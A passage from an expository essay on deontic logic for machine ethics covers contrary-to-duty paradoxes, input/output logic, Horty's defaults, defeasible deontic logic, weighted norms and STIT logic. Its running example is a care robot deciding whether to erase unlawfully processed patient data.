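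In the last row, neither world is at least as good as the other, so there is no optimal ¬L-world, and O(B/¬L) is vacuously true for every B. If a designer forgets to compare two worlds, the robot is therefore obliged to do everything under optimality, but may bring about either world under maximality. Maximality is the safer choice, though it makes an oversight look like a deliberate permission.

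Maximality does not help if the ranking contains a cycle, as when world a is better than b, b is better than c, and c is better than a. Majority voting can produce such cycles. Parent describes one remedy, which counts a world as at least as good as another whenever a chain of comparisons leads from the first to the second. All the worlds in a cycle are then equally good.

There may also be no best world because the worlds keep getting better. Suppose the robot ought to erase the data as quickly as possible and, for any delay, a shorter one is possible and better. Then no erasure is the best, and every obligation is true again. The limit assumption rules out such cases by requiring best worlds to exist. Lewis objected to it and used a truth condition that does not require best worlds: O(B/A) is true if some world with A and B is better than every world with A and ¬B. On this account, the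 robot ought to erase the data within a second, within half a second, and so on for every limit above zero. Each obligation is sensible, but the robot cannot fulfil them all.

### Åqvist's systems E, F and G

Åqvist's three systems correspond to increasingly strong assumptions about the ranking.

System E assumes nothing about how worlds are ranked from better to worse. Åqvist left open whether its axioms suffice to prove every formula that is true in all models of this kind. Parent's *Completeness of Åqvist's Systems E and F* shows that they do, whether "best" means optimal or maximal, and that requiring all worlds to be comparable does not change which formulas are valid. Like SDL, E is decidable. In E, O(B/A) and O(¬B/A) can both be true only when there are no best A-worlds, and then everything is obligatory given A, so E is not much use for representing genuine conflicts between norms.

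System F adds the principle that if A is possible, O(B/A) and O(¬B/A) are not both true. This applies axiom D to each possible condition and corresponds to the limit assumption.

System G also assumes that all worlds are comparable and that the ranking is transitive, so if a is at least as good as b, and b is at least as good as c, then a is at least as good as c. Some moral philosophers and economists have questioned transitivity, but it is useful here. In general, O(B/A) does not entail O(B/A & C), since the best A-worlds need not be C-worlds. If it did, O¬E would entail O(¬E/¬L) and the paradox would return. But van der Torre and Tan point out that we often want to strengthen a condition this way. For example, if Smith ought not to murder Jones, then surely he ought not to murder him in the morning.

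G allows this when the added condition is permitted: O(B/A) and P(C/A) together entail O(B/A & C). P(C/A) means that some of the best A-worlds are C-worlds. By transitivity, any world that is best among those with both A and C is as good as these, so it is also one of the best A-worlds, and B holds in it. "It is morning" is presumably permitted in this sense, but "Smith murders Jones" is not, so the rule does not apply to the gentle murder case.

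Suppose the robot has two unrelated duties, to process data lawfully and to keep the medicine cabinet locked. If it processes data unlawfully, G does not guarantee that it still ought to keep the cabinet locked, because the added condition is forbidden. A sensible ranking will place unlawful worlds with a locked cabinet above those with an open one, but the designer has to ensure this.

Van der Torre and Tan try a different restriction, which allows strengthening whenever the new condition is compatible with fulfilling the obligation. This restriction alone doesn't prevent the contradiction. O¬M entails O¬G by closure, and because one can murder without murdering gently, O¬G can be strengthened to O(¬G/M), which contradicts O(G/M). They therefore require all strengthening of conditions in a proof to come before any use of closure. This blocks the contradiction while keeping both forms of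 inference, but it makes the validity of a step depend on the steps before it.

### What should the robot do now?

The main objection to the dyadic approach is that factual detachment fails. One would like to infer OE from O(E/¬L) and ¬L, but in the ranking above, OE is false at world 4. The truth of OE depends only on world 1, the best world overall, where the robot does not erase the data.

Worse, the logic implies that the robot ought to keep them. OL and O(¬E/L) entail O¬E by deontic detachment, the inference from "given A, B is obligatory" and "A is obligatory" to "B is obligatory". This is valid because, if L holds in all the best worlds, those worlds are also the best L-worlds. Van der Torre and Tan note that combining both kinds of detachment brings the paradox back, since it would produce both OE and O¬E.

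A defender can reply that the robot should instead ask what is obligatory given what it has done, and the answer is O(E/¬L). This works in practice, and input/output logic deliberately takes this approach by treating the facts as inputs to a set of rules. But somebody still has to decide which facts belong in the condition. If I am not going to keep a promise, it does not follow that I ought to apologise instead, because I can still keep it. Judith DeCew argued that a fact must be settled, not merely true, before it can trigger an unconditional obligation. A robot that took all its own future actions as given could excuse itself from any duty by planning to violate it.

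Åqvist's systems can express that A is settled with the formula □A, which is true when A holds in every world of the model. If □¬L is true, then every world is a ¬L-world, so the best ¬L-worlds are the best worlds overall, and OE follows from O(E/¬L). But □¬L also entails O¬L, that the robot ought to process the data unlawfully, which contradicts OL in F. The robot can therefore obtain the new instruction OE only by giving up OL, the norm it violated.

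Logicians who blame the material conditional have tried other meanings of "if". The counterfactual "if it were the case that" can replace the arrow in L → O¬E and ¬L → OE. The sentences are then consistent and independent, and OE follows from the facts, but so does O(L & E), the pragmatic oddity. Daniel Bonevac instead reads "if" as "if, then normally", and lets an obligation derived from the facts prevail over one derived from another obligation. The robot then concludes OE and no longer concludes O¬E. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that such a logic confuses violation with defeat, because in a contrary-to-duty case the agent has broken a norm that nothing overrode.

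### Actual and ideal obligations

José Carmo and Andrew Jones introduced two unconditional operators in place of one. OₐB means that B is actually obligatory, in view of what is now fixed, and OᵢB means that B is ideally obligatory. Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026), in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, call the second kind primary obligation and explain the motivation, which is that an obligation does not disappear when somebody violates it.

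The system of 2002 also distinguishes two kinds of possibility. Something is actually possible if it is still open given, among other things, what the agents have decided to do. It is potentially possible if it would be open if they decided otherwise. Something is fixed, in either sense, if its opposite is not possible in that sense. The two rules of detachment are:

- If O(B/A) is true, A is actually fixed, and both B and ¬B are actually possible, then OₐB.
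- If O(B/A) is true, A is potentially fixed, and both B and ¬B are potentially possible, then OᵢB.

For the robot, it is actually fixed that it has processed the data unlawfully, but it can still erase or keep them. By the first rule, OₐE is true, so it ought to erase them. Suppose we also count lawful processing as potentially possible, because the robot could have decided differently. Then Oᵢ(L & ¬E) follows, meaning that ideally the robot ought to process the data lawfully and keep them. This does not contradict OₐE, since the two obligations have different operators, and the robot can represent its violation by combining OᵢL with ¬L. The pragmatic oddity does not arise either, because L is no longer actually possible, so OₐL does not follow and cannot be combined with OₐE. Once the robot has erased the data, it can no longer keep them, so OₐE lapses.

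This is much more than a single operator can provide, but the designer must specify what is fixed and in which sense. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises two further objections. "Ought" does not seem to change its meaning between "you ought to keep your promise" and "you ought to apologise". It is also unclear which of the two kinds of obligation should guide action. They cannot both do so, because the robot cannot both keep the data and erase them. If only actual obligations guide action, an agent can escape a duty by deciding not to fulfil it. As soon as you decide to break a promise, breaking it counts as actually fixed, and your actual obligation is to apologise, even though you could still change your mind.

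The last objection does not affect the care robot if its violation has already happened, but it is serious for a machine that plans ahead. If the robot's decision to process some data unlawfully tomorrow counts as fixed today, its actual obligation will be to erase the data afterwards, not to abandon the plan. A designer can avoid this by not counting the robot's own decisions as fixed, but that removes much of the reason for distinguishing between actual and potential possibility.

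### Separating the duties by time

Perhaps the two obligations differ only in when they apply. Before the robot processes the data, it ought to process them lawfully and keep them. Afterwards, if it has processed them unlawfully, it ought to erase them. To represent this, we can give each obligation a time and rank only the worlds that are still possible at that time. At first all four worlds are possible, and the best is 1, so OL and O¬E are true. Once the robot has processed the data unlawfully, only 3 and 4 remain. The best of these is 3, so OE is true.

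"Ought" has the same meaning throughout, and the robot can record its violation by noting that OL was true before it acted and that it did not bring about L. It also cannot escape the duty by making plans, because lawful processing remains open until the robot has actually done something else. A remaining problem, familiar from the Good Samaritan paradox, is that O¬L is true after the violation. Adopting Carmo and Jones's requirement that an obligation concern something still open can remove this problem.

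A temporal logic requires a time for every norm. Van der Torre and Tan observe that temporal logics usually assume a delay between the condition and the obligation, and that these logics need additional machinery to represent the paradox. The gentle murder example fits this pattern poorly because the murder and its gentleness happen at the same time. The formalization must therefore include a moment when it is already settled that Smith will murder Jones, but not yet how he will do it.

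Some contrary-to-duty obligations involve no sequence of events. Suppose that a patient's record must not be in a shared folder, but that if it is there, it must be encrypted. Both rules apply at every moment. As long as the robot can still remove the record, the best open worlds are those in which it does, and the logic yields no unconditional duty to encrypt the record in the meantime. Carmo and Jones designed their system to cover such timeless cases. In their system, if the robot has decided to leave the record in the folder, it has an actual obligation to encrypt it. But the robot then no longer has an actual obligation to remove the record, even though it still could.

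## Obligation as the output of rules that can be overridden

A ranking of worlds does not show conflicts between norms, because whoever ranked the worlds has already decided which norm matters more. People who draft regulations rarely make that decision. They write one norm at a time, and sometimes two of their norms require actions that cannot both be performed.

Lou Goble calls such a case a normative conflict in the *Handbook of Deontic Logic and Normative Systems*. In his example, Ada has promised to take her son to the circus on Friday afternoon but also ought to attend a committee meeting then. The conflict is resolvable if one ought has priority over the other, and irresolvable if neither does. The care robot faces a similar conflict if it has processed data unlawfully and a legal claim depends on those data. It ought to erase them by (3) and ought not to by (5).

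### Why conflicts break the standard logic

In SDL, OA and O¬A contradict each other by axiom D. Ada's duties to go to the circus and to attend the meeting don't quite have this form, but they lead to a pair that does. In her circumstances, going to the circus means missing the meeting, so by closure she ought to miss the meeting, and she also ought to attend it.

Dropping D and leaving the rest of SDL alone removes the contradiction, but, as in Chisholm's paradox, a single conflict then makes everything obligatory:

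1. OA (premise).
2. O¬A (premise).
3. A → (¬A → B), a tautology.
4. O(¬A → B), from 1 and 3 by closure.
5. OB, from 2 and 4 by axiom K.

Logicians call this result deontic explosion because B can be any sentence. If two of a robot's rules about a patient's file conflicted, the robot would be obligated to do everything, including unplugging every machine on the ward.

Goble gives another argument against conflicts that does not use D. If Ada ought to do each of two conflicting things, then she ought to do both (aggregation), and if she ought to do both, then she can ("ought implies can"). But she can't do both, because they conflict. The argument also covers larger conflicts, such as three errands of which the robot has time for any two. Anyone who accepts that conflicts occur must therefore give up either aggregation or "ought implies can", and also either closure or D.

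Chellas's minimal logic has no aggregation, and so it tolerates conflicts without explosion. The price is the loss of some inferences that people need. From "honour your father or your mother" and "do not honour your mother", it should follow that you ought to honour your father, and the natural proof combines the two commands. In 1973 Bas van Fraassen considered a compromise on which OA and OB yield O(A & B) only when A and B are consistent with each other. This licenses the inference about the father. It also brings back the explosion, as van der Torre and Tan show:

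1. OA (premise).
2. O¬A (premise).
3. O(A ∨ B), from 1 by closure.
4. O(B & ¬A), from 2 and 3 by consistent aggregation.
5. OB, from 4 by closure.

The proof works for every B that is compatible with ¬A, and swapping A and ¬A covers the others. Giordani (2020) finds the same problem with the corresponding principles about reasons. Van der Torre and Tan again solve it by ordering the steps of a proof, so that all aggregation comes before any weakening. The proof above breaks this order, because line 3 weakens a norm before line 4 combines it with another. In the example of the parents, somebody gave the command "your father or your mother", so the proof can start by combining.

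Van Fraassen wondered whether a logic of ought-statements could draw this distinction, or whether drawing it required a language for talking about the imperatives themselves. Makinson and van der Torre, Horty, and Governatori all represent the norms directly. Their systems keep a list of the norms that somebody laid down and compute the obligations from it.

### Duties that give way

The philosophical model for these systems is W. D. Ross's 1930 theory of prima facie duties. A prima facie duty is one that would determine what a person ought to do if nothing else were relevant. Ada has two such duties, one from her promise and one from her membership of the committee. What she ought to do all things considered depends on which duty is weightier in the circumstances. On the traditional reading of Ross, all-things-considered duties cannot conflict, even when prima facie duties do.

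Sven Ove Hansson argues in the *Handbook* that weighing prima facie norms against each other suits the complexity of moral life much better than writing a complete list of exceptions into the rules. In his example, I have promised to meet my six-year-old nephew at the railway station. On the way I come across an accident victim whom I could help with mouth-to-mouth resuscitation, which excuses me from being on time. But I recognise the victim as someone with a deadly blood-borne disease, he is bleeding from the mouth, and I have a sore lip. I am therefore permitted not to resuscitate him, and if I can't help in any other way, I must meet my nephew after all. The example could be extended further, and a rule about promises that included every exception would also have to mention murder, rape and the prevention of wars.

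A defeasible rule is one whose conclusion holds unless a stronger applicable rule overrides it. Adding premises can remove a conclusion drawn from such rules, which never happens in ordinary entailment, including SDL's. For example, "I ought to be at the station" follows from the promise, but no longer follows once we add the accident.

### Norms as pairs

David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced input/output logic in *Input/output logics* (2000). They start from the point behind Jørgensen's dilemma, that norms are neither true nor false. In *What is Input/Output Logic?* (2007), they complain that most deontic logicians accept this but still apply "not" and "or" to norms as if they were statements. In their system a norm is an ordered pair (a, x) rather than a formula, where a is a condition and x is what the norm requires under that condition. The norms of the care robot become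 (⊤, L), (L, ¬E), (¬L, E) and (C, ¬E), where ⊤ is any trivial truth.

The simplest output operation has three steps:

1. Take the known facts together with everything that follows from them.
2. Find each pair whose condition is among these, and collect what it requires.
3. Add everything that follows from the collected requirements.

The system does not carry the facts over into its output, so it avoids the ranking logics' awkward theorem that A is obligatory given A.

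Makinson and van der Torre define four operations, which differ in two respects:

| Operation | Reasons from alternatives | Reuses output as input |
|---|---|---|
| simple-minded | no | no |
| basic | yes | no |
| simple-minded reusable | no | yes |
| basic reusable | yes | yes |

To illustrate the second column, suppose the robot must be quiet if the patient is asleep, and must be quiet if the patient is reading. It knows that the patient is doing one or the other, but not which. Basic output includes being quiet, but simple-minded output does not, because neither condition on its own follows from what the robot knows. To illustrate reuse, suppose the robot must call the doctor if the patient has a fever, and must prepare the chart if it calls the doctor. Given a fever, only the reusable operations include preparing the chart in their output.

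None of the four operations handles violations on its own. Given ¬L, simple-minded output contains both L and E, which is the pragmatic oddity again. Reusable output is worse because L triggers (L, ¬E), which makes the output contradictory.

Makinson and van der Torre therefore add a constraint. They look for maximal sets of norms whose output is consistent with the facts, meaning that adding any other norm from the list would make the output inconsistent with the facts. For the robot, there is only one such set, which contains every norm except (⊤, L). Its output is E and whatever follows from E, so the robot ought to erase the data. The norm the robot violated remains on the list, where an auditor can still find it.

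Adding the fact C, that a legal claim depends on the data, produces two largest sets: one without (C, ¬E), which outputs E, and one without (¬L, E), which outputs ¬E. Accepting only what both outputs contain leaves the robot with no instruction about the data. Accepting what either output contains gives it two conflicting duties but no explosion. The third option is to choose one of the sets, but the system so far provides no grounds for the choice.

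Makinson and van der Torre acknowledge the weak points of this construction, and illustrate them with examples including one about a holiday cottage, adapted from Prakken and Sergot. The cottage must not have a fence or a dog, but if it has a dog, it must have a fence and a warning sign. It has a dog. If the ban on fences and dogs is a single norm, the constraint removes it, and the cottage must have a fence and a sign. If a drafter writes the ban as two norms, one on fences and one on dogs, the constraint requires removing only the ban on dogs. The ban on fences then conflicts with the duty to put one up, so there are two largest sets of norms instead of one. If the ban is a single norm and there is no rule about what to do when there is a dog, the constraint removes the whole ban, and a fence is no longer forbidden.

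I think this dependence on wording is partly a virtue, and a case in Hansson's chapter supports this. A school requires four hours of schoolwork every day. In one version of the story, the headmaster makes an exception requiring pupils to spend Sundays outdoors. In the other, the school board rewrites the rule to cover every day except Sunday and adds a separate rule that pupils must spend Sundays outdoors. Pupils must do the same things in both versions. But if the board later abolishes the Sunday rule, pupils have to work on Sundays in the first version and not in the second. The way a norm is divided up can therefore carry legal information. In the cottage case, though, someone who wrote "no fence or dog" rather than "no fence and no dog" probably didn't mean to settle what happens when there is a dog.

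### Horty's prioritised defaults

John Horty's theory builds the choice between norms into the system. A default is a defeasible rule that presents its condition as a reason for its conclusion. A theory consists of some facts, some defaults and a priority relation among the defaults. Horty then considers scenarios, which are sets of defaults that an agent might act on. Relative to a scenario, a default is:

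- triggered, if the facts and the scenario's conclusions entail its condition;
- conflicted, if they entail the negation of its conclusion;
- defeated, if a triggered default with higher priority has a conclusion that, given the facts, rules out its own.

A scenario is acceptable if it contains exactly those defaults that are triggered but neither conflicted nor defeated. (A further condition, which makes no difference here, excludes defaults that support each other in a circle.)

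Suppose again that the robot has processed the data unlawfully and that a legal claim depends on them. These facts conflict with the default for (1) and trigger both (3) and (5). Nothing triggers (2). If (5) has priority, the only acceptable scenario contains (5) alone, and the robot ought to keep the data. If neither has priority, there are two acceptable scenarios, one with (3) and one with (5).

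Horty describes two ways of deriving obligations from several scenarios. On the first, something is obligatory if any acceptable scenario supports it. Ada then ought to go to the circus and ought to attend the meeting, but it does not follow that she ought to do both. On the second, something is obligatory only if all the acceptable scenarios support it, so she ought to do one or the other. The second reading is more useful to a machine that has to act, since doing either satisfies the obligation, but a machine needs the first if it later has to explain itself or make amends to a disappointed child.

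Hansson's nephew example shows that priorities alone do not always give the right answer. If the reason to avoid infection outranks the reason to resuscitate, which in turn outranks the promise, then on the definition above the default about resuscitation defeats the promise, because it is triggered and has higher priority. This holds even though the risk of infection defeats the default about resuscitation. So I would have no duty to meet my nephew, although nothing now prevents me. Horty's fuller theory can repair this by treating the risk of infection as a reason to disregard the default about resuscitation, which then no longer counts as triggered. But the designer has to recognize that the risk is a reason of this kind. Horty also uses defaults to answer philosophers who deny that morality has general principles.

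### Defeasible deontic logic

Guido Governatori and his colleagues developed defeasible deontic logic mainly for legal texts. In *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025) use language models to write rules in this logic. They describe a rule as having a name, a list of premises and one conclusion. Premises and conclusions are simple sentences or their negations, with or without a deontic operator in front. A priority relation determines which of two conflicting rules prevails when both apply.

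A conclusion has to pass a test that resembles an argument between two sides:

1. There must be an applicable rule for it, meaning a rule whose premises are all established.
2. Collect every rule for the opposite conclusion.
3. For each of these, show either that it does not apply or that an applicable rule with higher priority defeats it.

Here are the robot's norms, with ⇒ for the defeasible "if ... then":

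- r1: ⇒ OL
- r2: L ⇒ O¬E
- r3: ¬L ⇒ OE
- r5: C ⇒ O¬E
- r5 has priority over r3.

Suppose first that the only fact is ¬L. Rule r3 supports OE, and it applies because its premise is ¬L. The rules for the opposite conclusion, r2 and r5, do not apply, because r2 requires L, which cannot be established, and r5 requires C, which is neither a fact nor the conclusion of any rule. The robot therefore ought to erase the data. It also has the duty OL, but this does not trigger r2, whose premise is L rather than OL, and so the system avoids Chisholm's paradox.

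Now suppose that C is also a fact. OE cannot be established, because r5 applies and no rule for erasure defeats it. Since r5 has priority over r3, the only applicable rule against O¬E, O¬E is established and the robot ought to keep the data.

| Facts | Priority | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ¬L | any | The robot ought to erase the data. |
| ¬L and C | r5 over r3 | The robot ought to keep the data. |
| ¬L and C | r3 over r5 | The robot ought to erase the data. |
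| ¬L and C | none | Neither obligation can be established. |

In the last row, two norms pull the robot in opposite directions, yet it may do as it likes if we call an action permitted whenever there is no established duty to the contrary. Governatori and Mullins, in *Deontic Closure and Conflict in Legal Reasoning*, argue that the designer of a logic for legal use has to settle both whether it should derive permissions from conflicting norms and whether obligations should be closed under implication. For a machine, I would treat an unresolved conflict as a reason to stop and ask somebody, so the software must be able to distinguish it from a case in which no norm applies.

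Legal exceptions often remove a duty without creating the opposite one, and the system can represent this with a permission. In Horner and colleagues' example from an Australian telecommunications code, a general rule forbids a supplier to close a customer's complaint, and a separate rule permits it if the customer consents, so the general rule doesn't have to mention consent. The General Data Protection Regulation similarly lifts the duty to erase data that are needed for a legal claim. A more faithful version of r5 might therefore be C ⇒ P¬E. With priority over r3, this rule blocks the duty to erase without forbidding erasure.

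The rules also give the right result in the nephew example if the excuse for being late depends on a duty to resuscitate and not merely on the accident. The promise gives me a duty to be at the station. The accident gives me a duty to resuscitate, and anyone with that duty is permitted to be late. But the risk of infection permits me not to resuscitate, and the rule granting this permission has priority over the rule about accidents. The duty to resuscitate therefore cannot be established, so the excuse does not apply and I ought to be at the station.

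Governatori and Antonino Rotolo added chains of compensatory obligations, which they write with ⊗. The rule ⇒ O(L ⊗ E) means that the robot ought to process the data lawfully and, if it violates this duty, ought to erase the data. To derive OE from this rule, one must show that OL is in force and that L is false. Rule r3, by contrast, requires erasure after any unlawful processing. If an emergency rule suspended the duty to process the data lawfully, r3 would still require erasure after unlawful processing, but the chain would not. A longer chain could also require the robot to report the matter if it fails to erase the data.

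The term "compensatory" is too optimistic for some of these cases. Paying a fine for late delivery may put things right between two companies, but erasing a patient's data does not undo the harm if somebody has already read them. Software that records only whether the chain ended in compliance cannot distinguish lawful processing from unlawful processing followed by erasure, so it should record which obligation in the chain was met.

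### When the machine does not know the facts

The robot in the first row of the table erases the data because C is not among its facts, and the logic treats any premise the robot cannot establish as one that fails. But there may be a legal claim that nobody has told the robot about, and erasure cannot be undone.

Engesser and Ciabattoni address this by letting norms depend on an agent's beliefs. To their fragment of Chellas's logic they add conditional norms with factual detachment and an operator for belief, which makes it possible to distinguish two rules for a driverless car:

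- Moving right is forbidden if the car believes that there is a cyclist on its right.
- Moving right is forbidden if the car cannot rule out that there is one.

If the car has no idea whether there is a cyclist, only the second rule applies.

The agent still chooses the action with the least total weight of violations, but it assumes the worst case when it lacks information. In one example, an emergency vehicle is approaching a car from behind. A norm of weight 1 requires the car to move right in that case, and a norm of weight 2 forbids it to move right if there is a cyclist. The car has information about the emergency vehicle but not about whether there is a cyclist. Staying put violates the first norm, which gives a total weight of 1. Moving right violates the second norm only if there is a cyclist, but the agent assumes there is one and assigns the move a weight of 2. The car therefore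 stays where it is, although moving would have been better if there is no cyclist.

The best choice given the agent's beliefs can thus differ from the best choice given the facts. Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that the two coincide under two main assumptions. The first is that the agent's beliefs settle which norms there are, whether each norm's conditions hold and whether an action would violate it. The second is that the agent's beliefs are true. A designer can satisfy the first assumption by rewriting the norms in terms of beliefs, as in the rule about cyclists who cannot be ruled out, but rewriting the norms cannot make the agent's beliefs true.

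Engesser and Ciabattoni also show that, without the belief operator, deciding whether a set of formulas is satisfiable is NP-complete. A solution is easy to check once found, but no known algorithm always finds one quickly. The problem is no harder than it is for ordinary propositional logic. If the norms meet the first condition, and no available decision is inconsistent with the facts and norms, the choice of action reduces in polynomial time to weighted partial MaxSAT. A solver for this problem takes some formulas that must be true and others that each have a weight. It looks for a way to make all the required formulas true while minimizing the total weight of the other formulas left false. If the agent's beliefs are also true, the solution is the best choice given the facts as well. Good solvers exist, but Engesser and Ciabattoni had not yet connected their logic to one, so its speed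 on realistic problems is unknown.

Answer set programming with weak constraints is a related method. A solution may violate a weak constraint but incurs a penalty, and the solver returns a solution with the lowest total penalty. If the constraints have levels, the solver minimises the penalties on the highest level first and uses lower levels only to break ties.

The cautious form of (5) forbids the robot to erase the data if it cannot rule out that a legal claim depends on them. This prevents the careless erasure. But a robot can hardly ever rule out a legal claim, so it might never erase anything, and the duty in (3) would then have no effect. Assuming the worst case makes a remote possibility count as much as a likely one. Engesser and Ciabattoni reject averaging over the possible situations instead, because these need not be equally likely. That is a good reason not to weigh them equally,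 but it is also a reason to use probabilities, which their logic doesn't have.

### Where the priorities come from

In all of these systems, a priority or weight that somebody entered determines whether the robot keeps the data or erases them. If we reverse the priority between r3 and r5, the reasoning is just as valid, but the robot does the opposite. The main objection to rule-based systems is that the moral judgment lies in choosing these priorities and weights, and the logic doesn't determine how to choose them.

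One legal principle for ranking norms is specificity, under which the more specific norm prevails over the more general. Engesser and Ciabattoni suggest giving more specific norms higher weights for this reason. But the principle does not help with (3) and (5), because neither condition is more specific than the other. Many data sets are processed unlawfully without any legal claim depending on them, and many legal claims depend on data that were processed lawfully. A drafter could make (5) the more specific norm by rewriting it as "if the data were processed unlawfully and a legal claim depends on them", but would then be deciding which norm should prevail.

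Another principle is that the norm from the higher authority prevails. Suppose that (5) came from a national law on court procedure. European Union law takes precedence over national law, so (3) would prevail and the robot would have to destroy the evidence, unless the regulation's own exception applied. Rank and specificity can also conflict, as when a specific company policy contradicts a general statutory right. The higher-ranking norm then normally prevails, so the principles themselves need an order of priority.

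Horty's theory allows for this, since the conclusion of a default can be that one default outranks another, and such defaults can conflict and have priorities of their own. The robot's theory could thus include "a norm from a higher authority outranks one from a lower authority" as a defeasible rule, and derive the ranking of (3) and (5) from their sources. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, uses arguments for a similar purpose. In his system, advisors represent stakeholders such as the user, the manufacturer and the police, and argue that a norm does not apply in the present context. Other arguments can attack these and so reinstate the norm. The result guides an agent that learns by trial and error. Alcaraz concedes that finding the reasons that defeat or reinstate a norm may be harder than writing down the norm, and proposes an algorithm that extracts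 them from data.

These replies show that priorities need not be arbitrary, and that a machine can sometimes derive them. But every such derivation depends on a ranking that somebody had to accept, so the replies don't show that logic alone can supply the priorities. I do not think this counts much against the systems, because in SDL too we have to assume that certain things are obligatory before we can derive what follows from them. A priority such as "r5 over r3" is at least a short, visible claim that a lawyer can dispute. The objection is stronger against numerical weights. There are legal sources for the claim that one norm prevails over another, but I know of none for the claim that it matters exactly twice as much.

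### What a sum leaves out

Engesser and Ciabattoni say that adding up violations adopts "a sort of utilitarian perspective". One effect is that an exception no longer works quite like an exception. Suppose that three norms require the robot to erase the data, each with weight 1, and that (5) is an exception to all of them, with weight 2:

| Norm | Weight | The robot keeps the data | The robot erases the data |
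|---|---|---|---|
| Erase data processed unlawfully | 1 | violated | met |
| Erase data if the patient asks | 1 | violated | met |
| Erase data after five years | 1 | violated | met |
| Keep data needed for a legal claim | 2 | met | violated |
| Total cost | | 3 | 2 |

The exception outweighs each general norm individually, but together the general norms outweigh it, so the robot erases the data. In defeasible deontic logic, with the exception (5) ranked above each of the others, the robot keeps the data however many general norms there are, because an overridden norm produces no duty. When weights are summed, an overridden norm still counts as violated, and its weight counts against the right action.

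Raising the weight of (5) to 4 solves the problem only until somebody adds another norm about erasure. With weak constraints, one can instead put the exception on a higher level, but then even the most trivial breach on that level outranks any number of serious breaches below it. This may be right for legal exceptions, but it is less plausible for moral duties in general.

The total also depends on how the norms are divided, as the output of input/output logic did in the cottage example. Engesser and Ciabattoni's language has no obligations about compound sentences, so "no fence or dog" has to become two prohibitions, and an owner with both a fence and a dog violates two norms instead of one. The designer can split the original weight between the two prohibitions, but has to remember to do so.

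Finally, adding up weights makes every conflict look either resolvable or like a tie between equally good options. If Ada's promise has weight 5 and her meeting weight 6, she ought to attend the meeting, and the verdict is the same for someone with no child and a meeting of weight 1. Yet Ada owes her son an explanation, and perhaps another trip to the circus. A program can keep a list of violated norms alongside the total and use it to trigger such duties. But the list won't distinguish a norm that Ada broke from one that never bound her because an exception applied, unless the designer writes the exception into the norm's condition. Engesser and Ciabattoni do this in a later version of their example, where the car must move right only if its information rules out a cyclist. This works for one exception, but Hansson argued that nobody can list every exception.

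## Obligation as attached to what an agent does

The logics considered so far derive duties without recording whose duties they are. In the running example, E meant "the robot erases the data". The logic treats that sentence as a single unit, so it does not represent the robot separately. OE would have the same logical consequences if E meant "a power surge erases the data".

"It ought to be that the data are gone" evaluates a state of affairs, whereas "this robot ought to erase the data" assigns the robot a task. Ruhr University Bochum's course notes *Session 10* (2019) illustrate the difference with "Albert ought to win the medal". This can mean that Albert deserves to win because he has trained hard, which puts no duty on him. It can also mean that he should train because his team needs the medal.

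Philosophers distinguish what ought to be the case (ought-to-be) from what an agent ought to do (ought-to-do). A machine needs the second, because it can only choose among its own actions. A robot given only "it ought to be that the data is erased" cannot determine whether to erase the data itself, ask an administrator to do it or wait for the next scheduled clean-up.

One proposal defines ought-to-do in terms of ought-to-be. "The robot ought to erase the data" then means "it ought to be that the robot sees to it that the data are gone". The operator O stays the same, and only "sees to it that" needs a new logic. John Horty traces the proposal to Alexius Meinong and Roderick Chisholm.

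### Seeing to it that

STIT logic takes its name from "sees to it that". Its models are trees in which time branches towards the future. Each point in the tree is a moment, with a single past and usually several possible futures. A history is one complete path through the tree. A statement about the future can be true on one history and false on another, so the logic evaluates sentences at a pair m/h, where m is a moment and h is a history that passes through it.

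An agent's choice at a moment is the set of histories that remain possible once the agent has acted. The choices available to an agent divide all the histories through that moment into sets that do not overlap. An agent cannot choose now between histories that only separate later. Agents choose independently, so whatever each of them chooses, at least one history belongs to all of their choices.

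Suppose that at moment m the robot can erase the data or leave them. At the same moment an administrator can run a clean-up, which would also delete them, or not run it. Four branches lead out of m:

| | The administrator runs the clean-up | The administrator does not |
|---|---|---|
| The robot erases the data | h1: gone | h2: gone |
| The robot leaves the data | h3: gone | h4: still there |

The robot's choices are the rows, {h1, h2} and {h3, h4}. The administrator's are the columns, {h1, h3} and {h2, h4}. Writing r for the robot, we can now state when it sees to something:

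- [r cstit: G] is true at m/h when G is true on every history in the robot's choice that contains h. The "c" stands for Brian Chellas.
- [r dstit: G] is true when, in addition, G is false on some history through m. The "d" stands for "deliberative".

On h1 and h2, the robot sees to it that the data are gone, because they are gone on both histories in its choice. They are also gone on h3, but there the robot does not see to it, because its choice also contains h4, where the data remain. Under the first operator, every agent always sees to it that two and two make four. The second operator rules this out by also requiring that things could have turned out otherwise.

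To add obligation, Horty gives each history a number representing its value. OA is true at m when A is true on all the best histories through m. The reduction gives the right answers in the Bochum version of Albert's case, where winning is worth 8, performing well without winning 5 and coasting 2. It ought to be that Albert wins, but it is not the case that he ought to see to it that he wins, because no choice of his guarantees that. He ought to see to it that he performs as well as he can.

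### The gambling problem

Horty (2001), in *Agency and deontic logic*, nevertheless rejects it, and his best-known argument uses the example of a bet. An agent has five dollars and can gamble them or refrain. If it gambles, it ends up with either ten dollars or nothing. If it refrains, it keeps the five.

The best history, with value 10, is the one on which the agent gambles and wins. Since the agent sees to it that it gambles on that history, it ought to be that the agent sees to it that it gambles and, by the reduction, the agent ought to gamble. The example does not assume that winning is likely. In the Bochum notes, losing is worth −20 instead of 0 and refraining is still worth 5, but under the reduction the agent still ought to gamble.

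The reduction is mistaken because the agent cannot choose the best history. It can only choose whether to gamble, and gambling could also lead to the bad history. A robot that followed the reduction would take any risk whose best outcome was better than every possible outcome of the safe option, however unlikely that best outcome was.

### Horty's dominance ought

Horty's replacement compares actions instead of single histories:

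1. Fix what all the other agents do. Call this a state.
2. Within a state, one action is at least as good as another if every history it leaves open is at least as good as every history the other leaves open.
3. One action dominates another if it is at least as good in every state and the reverse does not hold.
4. An action is optimal if no available action dominates it.
5. The agent ought to see to it that A, written ⊙[r cstit: A], if every optimal action guarantees A.

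The gambling case has no other agents, and so only one state. Gambling may yield 10 or 0, while refraining yields 5. Neither action dominates the other, so both are optimal and the agent has no duty to gamble or to refrain. This result seems right if nobody knows the odds.

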